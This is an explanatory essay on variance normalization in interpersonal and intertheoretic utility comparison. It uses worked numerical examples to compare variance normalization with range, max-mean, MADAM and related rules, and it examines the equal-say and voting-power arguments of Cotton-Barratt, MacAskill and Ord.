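# Variance normalization of individual utilities and the choice of reference distribution

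## What problem does variance normalization solve, and how is it done?

Variance normalization puts several people's preferences on one scale so that a decision-maker can add them up. Utilitarians need such a scale, as does anyone else who ranks options by summing their value to each person. The method divides each person's utilities, the numbers that represent that person's preferences, by the standard deviation of those utilities, which measures how far they spread around their average. Everyone's utilities then have the same spread, and the option with the highest total ranks first.

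Owen Cotton-Barratt set out variance normalization in a 2013 manuscript. The fullest account is *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord 2020), which compares it with its competitors and tentatively concludes that it is the best of them.

Computing the standard deviation of a person's utilities requires a probability for each option, which determines how much that option counts towards the person's average. These probabilities form the reference distribution, and changing them can change whose preferences prevail.

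### Why preferences leave the unit open

In modern economics, a utility function uses numbers to represent one person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone who meets four conditions has such a function. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, her preferences never run in a circle. Third, if she ranks an option between two others, some gamble on those two is as good to her as that option. Fourth, mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not change which of them she prefers.

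The proof also shows how to find the numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben must jointly choose one of four options, A, B, C and D. Ana likes A best and D least, and is indifferent between B and C. We assign 1 to A and 0 to D, then ask her what chance of getting A, and otherwise D, would be exactly as good as getting B for certain. If she answers 90%, B and C both get 0.9. These numbers predict all her choices among gambles on the four options, because she ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

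The choice of 1 for A and 0 for D was arbitrary. We could instead assign 10 to A and −90 to D. Ana's same answer would then put B and C at 0, the average value of a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −90. Both scales represent the same preferences. In general, if a function u represents someone's preferences, so does k × u + c, for any positive k and any c, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ana's choices do fix the ratios between gaps, so on every version of her scale, the step from D up to B is nine times the step from B up to A.

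Ben's preferences have the same pattern over different options. He likes B best and C least, and A and D tie at the 90% mark.

| Option | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | −90 |
| D | −90 | 0 |

Adding across the rows gives A and B 10 each, and C and D −90 each. If we write Ana's utilities in a unit a third the size, they become 30, 0, 0 and −270. A's total rises to 30, B's stays at 10, and A wins. If we rescale Ben's utilities in the same way instead, B wins by the same margin, although neither person's preferences have changed. C and D never win, whatever the units, because Ben is indifferent between A and D while Ana much prefers A, and Ana is indifferent between B and C while Ben much prefers B. The choice between A and B, on which Ana and Ben disagree, therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

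So the sum of different people's utilities has no definite value until somebody fixes the units. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, nothing in Alice's or Bob's utility function gives meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea is twice as big for her as the gap between beer and vodka is for him. The worry is much older than the mathematics. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) opens with a remark by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wrote of summing different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Bentham meant happiness, though, and someone who thinks of utility as pleasure and pain can at least hope that feelings have a natural unit, whereas a utility function built from choices has none.

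*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes judgments about levels (Ana is as well off with x as Ben is with y) from judgments about differences (Ana would gain as much from swapping y for x as Ben would from swapping z for w). Ranking options by the sum of utilities requires only comparisons of differences, because giving Ana 50 more points for every option raises every total by 50 and leaves their order unchanged. A normalization rule therefore only has to choose one number per person, the k in k × u + c.

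Fleurbaey and Zuber observe in *Fair Utilitarianism* that utilitarianism has long dominated economics without a settled method for measuring utility comparably between people, and that work on economic policy has often simply assumed that everybody has the same utility function. They call that assumption unrealistic. Using utilities as people report them is no better. Aziz (2019) points out in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that an agent who reports higher utilities than everyone else for every item will receive all the items under a rule that maximizes the sum.

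### Range normalization, the older answer

The simplest fix is range normalization, which economists also call the zero-one rule. It gives each person's worst option the value 0 and their best option the value 1. Ana's utilities become 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and Ben's become 0.9, 1, 0 and 0.9. A and B then total 1.9 each, and C and D total 0.9 each. Tripling Ana's original utilities makes no difference, because the rule divides by her range, which also triples.

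Similar normalization is routine in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and the division of goods. Aziz reports that papers in the field usually scale each agent's utilities to sum to 1 over all the items, a convention called unit-sum. One reason Aziz lists is fairness: a voter with a total of 1 to spread over the alternatives has something like one vote. Economists call summing normalized utilities "relative utilitarianism", a name that goes back to a 1999 paper by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens.

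The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same rule in 2000 for a different problem, how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. Within each decision, Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories treats every theory's best available action as equally right and every theory's worst as equally wrong. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) compares this to range voting, in which every voter scores every candidate between fixed limits. In its example, two equally credible theories rate three options. One rates A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other rates them at 0, 90 and 100. If the ratings are added as they stand, C beats B by 100 to 99, with A far behind, but only because the second theory's numbers are ten times larger. Rescaled to a common range of 10, the second theory's ratings become 0, 9 and 10. As one would expect, B, which both theories rate close to their best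 option, now wins with 18, against 10 for each of the others.

Amartya Sen doubted in 1970 that the rule was fair. Giving everyone the same maximum and minimum utility looks even-handed, Sen wrote, but so do other systems, such as giving the worst alternative 0 and making the utilities of all the alternatives sum to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later raised a similar objection to Lockhart, asking why we should equalize the gap between maximum and minimum rather than the gap between maximum and mean.

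According to Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Daniel Hausman held in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way of comparing preferences between people, that it is unfair, and that well-being therefore cannot consist in the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub denies that it is the only way, as do Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who offer several other rules as proof. Range normalization needs only a list of the options, but their preferred rule, variance normalization, also needs a probability for each option. Ana's and Ben's preferences do not contain those probabilities, so someone who shares Hausman's starting point could reply that the comparison rests partly on something other than preference.

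### The procedure, step by step

For a finite list of options the calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a reference distribution: a probability p(x) for every option x, with the probabilities summing to 1. Use the same one for everybody.
2. For each person, compute the mean utility, μ = Σ p(x) u(x).
3. Compute the variance, σ² = Σ p(x) (u(x) − μ)², and take its square root, the standard deviation σ.
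4. Divide all of that person's utilities by σ.
5. For each option, add up the results over all the people, and choose the option with the highest total.

Only steps 2 and 3 use the probabilities, to set the size of each person's unit. The probabilities do not weight the options in the final sum, so step 5 treats an option with a probability of 1% the same as any other.

Suppose each of the four options has a probability of one quarter. Ana's mean utility is then (10 + 0 + 0 − 90) / 4 = −20. Her utilities differ from that mean by 30, 20, 20 and −70. The squares of these differences are 900, 400, 400 and 4,900, which average 1,650, so her standard deviation is √1,650, or about 40.6. Ben's column contains the same four numbers in another order, so his standard deviation is the same.

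| Option | Ana ÷ 40.6 | Ben ÷ 40.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | −2.22 | −2.22 |
| D | −2.22 | 0 | −2.22 |

A and B tie. If Ana's utilities had been 30, 0, 0 and −270, her standard deviation would have been about 121.9 and her normalized column would have been the same.

The divisor has to be the standard deviation, not the variance. Abram Demski's otherwise clear summary, *Comparing Utilities* (2020), describes the method as dividing utilities by their variance so that the variance becomes one, but dividing by σ² would leave a variance of 1/σ². It would also make the result depend on the arbitrary unit again, since doubling all of Ana's numbers would quadruple her variance and so halve her weight.

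The five steps don't subtract the mean, though readers who know the z-score, (u − μ)/σ, may expect them to. If every total includes the same people, subtracting the mean is harmless but unnecessary, because it reduces a person's normalized utility by μ/σ for every option and so shifts all the totals by the same amount. Ana's and Ben's means are both −20, so using z-scores raises every total by about 0.98, to 1.23 for A and B and −1.23 for C and D, without changing the order or the gaps. If the options differ in who will exist, a constant added for each person does matter, and variance normalization does not determine what it should be.

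If a person is indifferent between all the options, their utilities have a standard deviation of zero and cannot be divided by it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat this as a special case and leave such a person's utilities unchanged. This does not affect the choice, because someone who gives every option the same utility adds the same amount to every total.

People who seem almost indifferent pose a harder problem, because somebody who barely minds which option wins gets the same standard deviation as somebody who minds desperately. The reply is that preferences over these options and gambles don't distinguish the two, because "barely" and "desperately" describe the size of a person's unit of utility, which those preferences leave open. Anyone who thinks there are further facts about how much people mind, perhaps visible in their faces or brains, has a reason to use those facts instead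 of a statistical rule, or at least to explain why the rule should override them.

The variance is easier to interpret as half the average squared gap between the utilities of two options drawn independently from the reference distribution, where the same option can be drawn twice. When the square is expanded, the average of (u(x) − u(y))² is the average of u(x)² plus the average of u(y)² minus twice the product of the two means, which equals 2 × (average of u² − μ²), or 2σ². For Ana, there are sixteen equally likely pairs of draws. Two have a gap of 100, four a gap of 90, four a gap of 10, and six no gap. The squared gaps average 3,300, so the variance is 1,650.

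This form of the variance leaves out the mean and measures how much is at stake for Ana, on average, in a choice between two options picked at random. Because the gaps are squared, large ones count far more than small ones. More than 99% of Ana's variance comes from pairs that include D, an option that neither she nor Ben would ever propose. A reference distribution that gave D a smaller probability would shrink her standard deviation and raise her weight relative to Ben's.

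### The rival rules

Variance is one of several measures of spread or distance that could serve as the common unit, and each gives a different rule.

Max-mean normalization, the alternative Sepielli mentioned, makes the gap between a person's best option and their mean utility the same for everyone. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, Stuart Armstrong interprets this gap as the amount of utility that someone who did not know their own preferences, and would otherwise pick at random, should be willing to give up to learn them. For Ana, whose best option has utility 10 and whose mean is −20, the gap is 30.

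Mean-min normalization equalizes, across people, the gap between mean utility and the utility of the worst option. With n equally probable options, a person's utilities measured from the worst option sum to n times that gap. So if everyone faces the same n options, mean-min normalization is equivalent to Sen's suggestion of fixing that sum.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define the other two. Normalizing by the mean absolute deviation from the median (MADAM) equalizes, across people, the average distance between an option's utility and the person's median utility. Normalizing by the mean absolute difference equalizes the average utility gap between two options drawn at random. The pairwise formula for variance uses the same gaps but squares them.

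Ana's and Ben's columns contain the same four numbers, so with equal probabilities every rule gives them the same unit and leaves A and B tied. To see how the rules differ, we can compare Ana with a third person, Cleo, who values two of the options at 50 and the other two at −50. Both have a range of 100, but Cleo's utilities are at the two ends of hers, while three of Ana's four are close together near the top. The last column of the table gives Ana's relative weight, which is how much one of her original utility units counts in the sum compared with one of Cleo's.

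| Rule | Quantity it equalizes | Ana | Cleo | Ana's weight relative to Cleo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | best minus worst | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Variance | standard deviation | 40.6 | 50 | 1.23 |
| Max-mean | best minus mean | 30 | 50 | 1.67 |
| Mean-min | mean minus worst | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| MADAM | average distance from median | 25 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between two random options | 37.5 | 50 | 1.33 |

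Ana's weight is nearly three times as large under MADAM as under mean-min. Sen and Sepielli concluded from this sort of variation that any choice among the rules is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree, and choose between the rules by asking which one gives people, or theories, an equal say.

All six rules fix each utility function's scale independently of the other functions. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls such normalizations individual, and calls a normalization collective if the scales depend on one another, as they do in bargaining solutions. Individual rules are easy to apply because nobody has to recompute Ana's unit when Ben changes his mind or Cleo joins the group.

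### Moral theories in the place of people

Although the method applies to people, its inventors were mostly thinking about moral theories. Someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism or some rival to it is true may want to weigh the two, much as one weighs uncertain facts. In this literature choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, replaces utility, and credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, replaces the number of people who hold a view. The recommended choice is the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, which is the sum, over all the theories, of credence times choice-worthiness. With variance normalization each option scores

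Σ credence × u(x) / σ,

with one term for each theory. If Ana's and Ben's columns belonged to two moral theories in which somebody had credences of 0.6 and 0.4, A would score about 0.15 and B about 0.10. A population of sixty people like Ana and forty like Ben would prefer A in the same proportion.

The unit of value in a moral theory that ranks options and gambles consistently is arbitrary, as it is for a person's utility, and the obvious ways of finding a shared unit tend to fail. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Both theories count saving two identical lives as twice as good as saving one, so one might equate the value of a saved life across them. But the exchange rate then depends on whose life is used. Suppose that saving a life adds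 nine years, and that the prioritarian takes the square root of years lived. For a 16-year-old, the gain is √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

MacAskill gives a second case, with average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. Option A has N people at well-being 100, option B has 10N people at 99, and option C has 1,000N people at 1. Whatever N is, B scores 99% of the best available on both theories, so it looks like the natural compromise for someone who gives each theory a credence of one half. Yet no fixed exchange rate delivers it every time. Let one unit of average well-being be worth M units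 of total well-being. When N is 1, B beats A only if M is below 890. When N is 10,000, B beats C only if M is above roughly 1,020. (MacAskill uses populations of 1 and 1,000 and finds a contradiction already there, but the working contains arithmetic slips, and with the figures corrected it takes a wider gap between the populations.)

MacAskill's thesis presents the method under the name "variance voting" and credits the formal results to Cotton-Barratt's manuscript, *Geometric reasons for normalizing variance to aggregate preferences*. The results grew out of conversations between the two about moral uncertainty, but they are equally results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. The thesis already compares variance with a rule based on distance from the median option. Their 2020 article with Toby Ord proves which assumptions lead to variance normalization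 and which lead to range normalization, MADAM or mean absolute difference. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's book draws on that article.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open what a common scale of this kind is for, and give three possible answers. It might describe how strongly people actually care, or how much is actually at stake according to each theory. It might be a fair way to combine views whatever the true comparison is, so that a "utility monster", someone with extremely strong preferences, does not dictate every outcome. Or it might be a convention for reaching a decision where no true comparison exists. For people, the second and third answers are easier to defend than the first, because two people whose utilities have equal variance may still differ in how much they care, if there is a fact about that. A rule that ignores this difference has to be justified by fairness or by the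 need to reach a decision.

Choosing a reference distribution is also harder when the method is applied to people instead of moral theories. One person torn between several theories has a single set of beliefs from which to draw the distribution, but each member of a group may have different beliefs, and the method needs one distribution for all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that this adds no new difficulty. They cite the philosopher John Broome, who showed that when people disagree about probabilities, no group ranking can both be coherent and follow the members' preferences wherever they are unanimous. Anyone who adds up utilities under uncertainty therefore already has to fix one set of probabilities.

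## Why should equal variance count as an equal say?

Preferences don't determine the unit of each person's utility, so a rule that fixes the units needs some other justification. Formal conditions provide only part of that justification. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) count people's utilities as comparable if everyone shares a unit, meaning that there is some "virtual commodity" of which t extra units raise each person's utility by exactly t. Range normalization passes this test, as do the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that the economist John Harsanyi recommended and the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. These methods differ only in the unit they use, and Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing a unit requires further economic or normative considerations.

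Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose the principle of equal say, which holds that if someone gives several moral theories equal credence, the theories should have equal influence over what she does. The counterpart for people is that equally entitled people should have equal influence over what the group does.

The argument for the principle starts from neutrality. Suppose a woman is much more confident in average than in total utilitarianism, and sets the units so that the two theories agree about worlds containing one person. In the real world of billions, the stakes of her decisions will then be huge according to total utilitarianism and tiny according to average utilitarianism. She will follow total utilitarianism almost every time her choice affects how many people exist, although she thinks it is probably false. If she instead makes the theories agree about worlds of 10^100 people,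 she will follow average utilitarianism almost every time, however little credence she gives it. In both cases, her choice of units settles almost all of these decisions, almost regardless of her credences.

Tiny credences can cause the same trouble. Someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and give the remaining 0.0001% to the view that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If a saved life has the same value on both theories, a lie is in expectation as bad as losing about 10^94 lives, so this person must not lie even to save everyone on Earth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it perverse that so small a credence should decide the matter.

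### Four shapes of preference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare four types of moral theory to see how each rule distributes influence, though the same types could equally describe people. A Top-Heavy theory rates most options close to the best and a few as extremely bad. A Bottom-Heavy theory rates most options close to the worst and a few as extremely good. A Bipolar theory puts nearly all options at one of two levels. An example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and all wrong acts are about equally wrong. An Outlier theory rates most options as roughly equal, but a few as extremely good and a few as extremely bad.

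The article shows these shapes without numbers. To add some, we assume ten equally probable options, with each type assigning utility 1 to its best option and 0 to its worst. The table gives each type's gap between best and worst after normalization, scaled so that Bipolar's gap is 1.

| Type | Utilities of the ten options | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | MADAM | Mean absolute difference |
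|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | five at 1, five at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outlier | one at 1, eight at 0.5, one at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 2.78 |
| Top-Heavy | nine at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 5 | 2.78 |
| Bottom-Heavy | one at 1, nine at 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 | 1.67 | 5 | 2.78 |

Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy preferences are mirror images, so it seems they should get the same weight. Max-mean normalization gives Top-Heavy nine times the weight of Bottom-Heavy, and mean-min does the opposite. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules for this reason, and they see no case for treating rare disasters differently from rare triumphs.

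Armstrong has long liked max-mean, and the asymmetry follows from what Armstrong wants a normalization to do. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) aims to give each utility function an equal shot at moving the outcome away from what a random policy would produce. A Top-Heavy person is nearly satisfied with a random option and can gain only 0.1 by getting her way, so giving her an equal shot means magnifying that 0.1. This is also a kind of equal say. Anyone who rejects it must hold that influence should depend on what a person stands to lose as well as on what she stands to gain. Armstrong came to doubt that the "random policy" is well defined, but variance normalization also needs an average over options, so the doubt affects both rules.

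Range normalization treats the mirror images alike, but according to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues it goes wrong with the other two types. When two options are drawn at random from the ten, a Bipolar person sees the largest possible gap between them half the time. An Outlier person sees the largest gap 2% of the time and no gap two-thirds of the time. Equal ranges therefore let Bipolar preferences prevail far more often, which is how a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying can outweigh a 99% credence in a bounded utilitarianism.

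Variance, MADAM and mean absolute difference all shrink Bipolar relative to the rest, but by different amounts. Outlier's gap is 2.24 times Bipolar's under variance and 5 times under MADAM. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that intuition does not settle which of the three is right, and that their preferred rules may do badly in other cases.

### Distance from indifference

A person who gives every option the same utility never affects the choice, and a person whose utilities are almost the same almost never does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure how much say a utility function has by its distance from the nearest uniform function, which assigns the same number to every option. They compare equal say to giving everyone the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from uniformity.

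A utility function over n options can be treated as a point with n coordinates, so its distance from the uniform functions is an ordinary geometric distance. With two options, A and B, the uniform functions form the diagonal line on which both coordinates are equal. In the article's example, three theories rate A and B at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). The uniform point nearest to (−4, 1) is (−1.5, −1.5), where both coordinates are the mean of −4 and 1, and the distance between the two points is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. The other two theories lie about 0.71 and 2.12 from the line. Equal say then means rescaling each theory until all three are equally far from the line.

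Proposition 1.1 of the article equates this distance with the standard deviation, which is not quite correct. The distance adds up the squared deviations while the variance averages them, so with n options the distance is √n times the standard deviation. Here the three standard deviations are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and each distance is √2 times as large. The error is harmless when everybody rates the same n options, because the factor √n is then the same for everyone. It matters when n varies, for instance if we combine decisions with different numbers of options. Someone who gives half the options 1 and the other half 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5 however many options there are, but her distance from uniformity is 0.71 with two options and 5 with a hundred.

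Averaging the squares instead of adding them removes the factor, and this is where the reference distribution comes in. Let the squared distance between u and the uniform function with value a be

Σ p(x) (u(x) − a)² = σ² + (μ − a)².

The right-hand side is smallest when a equals the mean μ, which leaves σ², so the distance from uniformity is now the standard deviation. The probability p(x) scales the axis for option x by a factor of √p(x), so the choice of reference distribution determines how far a person's utilities lie from indifference. If all four options in the earlier example have equal probability, Ana lies 40.6 from indifference. If D, the option she hates, has a probability of 1% and the others 33% each, she lies only 10.4 from it. Ordinary Euclidean distance corresponds to equal probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their argument assumes this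 symmetry.

They also consider other ways to measure distance. One is to add up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of their squares. The nearest uniform function then sits at the median, because moving it from there brings it closer to at most half of the utilities and further from the rest. Ana's distance is 10 + 0 + 0 + 90 = 100, four times her average distance from the median, so equalizing this distance gives MADAM. Another is to count only the largest difference. The nearest uniform function then sits halfway between the best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range (50 for Ana), so equalizing it gives range normalization.

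These three distances belong to an infinite family. The argument excludes max-mean and mean-min, because reversing all of a person's preferences can change both of those gaps but leaves every distance in the family unchanged. Within the family, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor Euclidean distance because only it treats all directions in the space equally. They concede that this reason is partly a matter of mathematical taste and would not be enough on its own.

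*Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) gives independent support for the Euclidean choice, though this support does not extend to comparisons between people. It studies the space of possible preferences over a set of options, where utility functions that represent the same preferences count as the same point. Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues required that relabelling the options leave all distances unchanged, and that if two people agree about a pair of gambles, everyone on the shortest path between them agree too. They proved that for four or more options, the only smooth geometry that meets both conditions is that of a round sphere. Each point on the sphere corresponds to utilities with a mean of 0 and a fixed sum of squares, which are the z-scores up to a constant factor.

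Durand and colleagues warn, however, that the representation "cannot be used for interpersonal comparison of utility levels or utility differences". The sphere measures how far apart two people's preferences are, but not how far either person is from indifference, because the construction has to leave indifference out. If u represents someone's preferences, so do 0.1u, 0.01u and so on, which come as close to a constant utility as one likes. The preferences themselves therefore have no fixed distance from indifference. Putting everyone on a sphere of the same radius is a decision that the geometry doesn't justify, but giving people an equal say is a reason to make it.

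Statisticians face a similar limit when they compare scientists' citation counts across disciplines. In *How to standardize (if you must)* (2017), D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci treat z-scores and range scaling as members of one class of standardizations. They find that a few weak assumptions determine the general form of such a rule, but the choice of summary statistics remains subjective.

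### The chance of tipping a decision

Equal say can also mean equal voting power. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the result, if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adapt this to theories with credences by asking what happens when a tiny amount of credence moves to a given theory. For people, we can imagine adding one more person to a large crowd.

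Suppose the crowd's total puts B ahead of A by a small margin, and Ana prefers A to B by a gap of Δ. Adding her utilities with weight p reverses the order only if the margin is smaller than about p × Δ. If small margins are all about equally likely, the chance that she reverses the order is proportional to Δ. A person with a gap of 100 is ten times as likely to change the decision as a person with a gap of 10.

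If equal say means an equal chance of tipping a decision, we should therefore equalize the average size of the gap Δ, which is the rule based on mean absolute difference. But a person also cares how much she gains when she tips a decision, and that gain is Δ too. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives Δ², so a person with a gap of 100 can expect to gain a hundred times as much from joining as a person with a gap of 10. The average squared gap is twice the variance, so if we count the size of the gain, we should equalize variance instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to count it. They note that election theorists usually leave it out because ballots don't record how strongly voters feel.

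Their Theorem 2.5 makes this exact. Let w(x) be the probability that option x is available in a decision. Under the conditions below, a normalization gives all theories the same chance of tipping a decision if and only if it equalizes

Σ w(x) w(y) |u(x) − u(y)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. It gives them the same expected gain if and only if it equalizes

Σ w(x) w(y) (u(x) − u(y))².

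The conditions concern the probabilities of the crowd's totals and of the decisions that might come up.

- Smoothness: the totals have a smooth probability distribution, so exact ties have no special likelihood.
- Boundedness: the chance of tipping a decision, divided by p, stays below some quantity that has a finite average over decisions.
- No favoured options: relabelling the options changes none of the probabilities.
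- No excluded totals: the probability density is above zero for practically every combination of totals.
- Independent availability: whether one option is available does not depend on which others are.

Of these, "no favoured options" is the least realistic, because real groups usually know that some proposals have no chance. Almost all of Ana's variance came from pairs that include D, and the theorem counts those pairs because it assumes D is as likely as any other option to be in contention. If everybody knows D will lose, her strong feelings about it give her no influence, yet they still reduce her weight in the choice between A and B. Independent availability can also fail, since the option of cancelling a project comes up only if the project exists.

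The proof also treats the number of options in a decision as independent of whether two particular options are among them, which does not follow from the options being available independently of one another. The error is negligible when there are very many options and each is rarely available, but with a handful of options whose availability differs widely, the quantity to equalize is no longer exactly the variance.

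The geometric argument leaves the reference distribution open, but the theorem determines it. The probabilities w(x) add up to the average number of options in a decision, and dividing each by that total gives a distribution that sums to 1. An option that is available in half of all decisions gets five times the probability of one that is available in a tenth of them. An option's probability does not depend on whether anybody would choose it. Someone who accepts the voting-power argument therefore cannot combine it with just any distribution.

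The result also depends on a requirement that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call self-consistency: the scale used to add up utilities must also be the scale used to measure each person's gain. They say this "does not sound like a strong constraint", but using a different scale for the gains changes the weights. Suppose we measured the gains in range-normalized units instead. Ana's chance of tipping a decision would still be proportional to her scaling factor k, but her gain would be proportional to 1 divided by her range. Equal expected gains would then require k to be proportional to the range divided by the variance. Ana and Cleo both have a range of 100, and their variances are 1,650 and 2,500, so Ana's weight relative to Cleo's would be 1.52 instead of 1.23. To get variance normalization, we must assume that a variance-normalized unit is worth the same to everybody, which is close to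 what the argument was supposed to establish.

### A fixed budget of votes

A third route to the same rule is to ask how people would spend a fixed allowance of votes. Let each person give any number of votes, positive or negative, to each option, provided that the squares of these numbers add up to no more than B. The option with the most votes wins. If a voter thinks that every pair of options is equally likely to be the close one, the value to her of a ballot v is proportional to the sum of (u(x) − u(y)) (v(x) − v(y)) over all pairs. This simplifies to a multiple of

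Σ (u(x) − μ) v(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two are equal only if one list is a positive multiple of the other. So her best ballot is proportional to her utilities minus their mean, and it uses the whole budget. This ballot consists of her z-scores multiplied by a constant that is the same for everyone, so adding up everyone's best ballots gives the same ranking as variance normalization.

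With a budget of 100, Ana's best ballot is 3.7 votes for A, 2.5 each for B and C, and 8.6 against D. Its value by the formula is 812, compared with 700 if she used the whole budget against D and 300 if she used it all for A. The result still holds when some pairs are more likely to be close than others, with probabilities p(x) p(y), provided the budget weights the squares by the same p(x). The reference distribution then determines how much of the budget a given number of votes on each option uses.

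Variance normalization appeared as a voting system long before the work on moral uncertainty. Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reproduces a passage from a 1988 book in which Samuel Merrill III proposed having voters rate candidates from 0 to 100 and converting each ballot to z-scores before counting. Merrill considers a voter whose utilities for four candidates are 100, 70, 50 and 0. If ratings are added up directly, she does better to exaggerate by submitting 100, 100, 0 and 0, which has an expected value of 4,000 against 3,533 for the honest ballot. With z-scores, the honest ballot is worth 97.1 and the exaggerated one 80, because exaggeration raises her standard deviation and so shrinks her scores. According to Merrill, James Coleman had derived an equivalent method in 1982 by solving for the counting method under which voters do best to submit ratings proportional to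 their utilities.

Merrill adds that honest ratings may no longer be optimal if some results are more likely than others. For example, if Ana is sure that the contest is between A and B, her best ballot is 7.1 for A and −7.1 for B, which widens the gap between them by 14.1 votes, compared with 1.2 for her honest ballot. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports Cotton-Barratt's finding that variance normalization resists lying when each utility function is reported without knowledge of what the others will be, but admits to not fully understanding the result. The budget argument suggests an explanation for it.

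The cap on squared votes is also used in a version of quadratic voting. In Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl's original version, x votes cost x² in money, and the proceeds go back to the other voters. Their main result, as summarized by Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, is that if voters agree on the probability that one more vote will change the outcome, a pricing rule leads to the choice with the highest total utility if and only if it is quadratic. Georgescu and colleagues analyse a version in which everyone gets the same number of credits instead of spending money, so each person's squared votes can add up to at most B. This system would produce variance normalization with equal probabilities if votes did not have to be whole numbers and every voter thought all pairs equally likely to be close.

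They also prove that their system, with or without a budget, sometimes rewards a voter for rating another option above her real favourite. In their model voters know one another's utilities, so this does not contradict the budget argument, which assumes that voters know nothing about how others will vote.

Lalley and Weyl's result does not automatically carry over to a fixed budget. When votes cost money, someone who cares twice as much about the outcome buys twice as many, so the total reflects how much people care, at least as measured by what they will pay. When everyone has the same number of credits and nothing else to spend them on, someone who cares twice as much cannot buy twice as many votes. The budget gives people equal voting power whether or not they care equally, so it is better described as a fair allowance than as a way to find the option with the highest total utility.

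### How much the arguments establish

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance normalization is "the uniquely best statistical normalization method", because it is the only one that follows from both of their formal arguments and because it follows from what they regard as the most natural version of each. But Armstrong, who worked on the problem with all three of them, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed "in a certain sense", since no normalization proved clearly superior in every way. Every rule they examined can give someone an incentive to misrepresent her utilities, and can make the ranking of two options depend on which other options exist.

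According to Armstrong, range normalization has the best formal properties. Like variance normalization, it treats a utility function and its reverse alike, but it is also unaffected by duplicate options and by distinctions nobody cares about between situations. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a reference distribution can handle duplicates by dividing an option's probability among its copies.

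Economists have also derived range normalization from axioms. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists derivations by Karni in 1998, Dhillon and Mertens in 1999 and Segal in 2000, and reports that Karni's starts from a condition of impartiality. People who think fairness requires range normalization can therefore cite theorems too. The voting-power argument distinguishes the case for variance, and its strength depends on whether one accepts the assumptions about ignorance and self-consistency.

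An equal say is weaker than it may sound, because it gives people equal influence only from a standpoint of ignorance about everyone else's preferences. Suppose that 51 people share one utility function and 49 people have exactly the opposite one. After normalization, the 49 cancel out all but two of the 51, so the group's ranking is identical to the majority's. The minority loses every decision, even though each of its members had the same say in advance as each member of the majority. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a related point in a note, comparing a theory with slightly less than full credence to a voting bloc that has all the power with less than 100% of the votes. People whose preferences resemble those of the majority will get more of what they want under any rule that adds up people's utilities with fixed weights, so someone who wants people to be equally satisfied needs a different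 kind of rule.

### When some people really do care more

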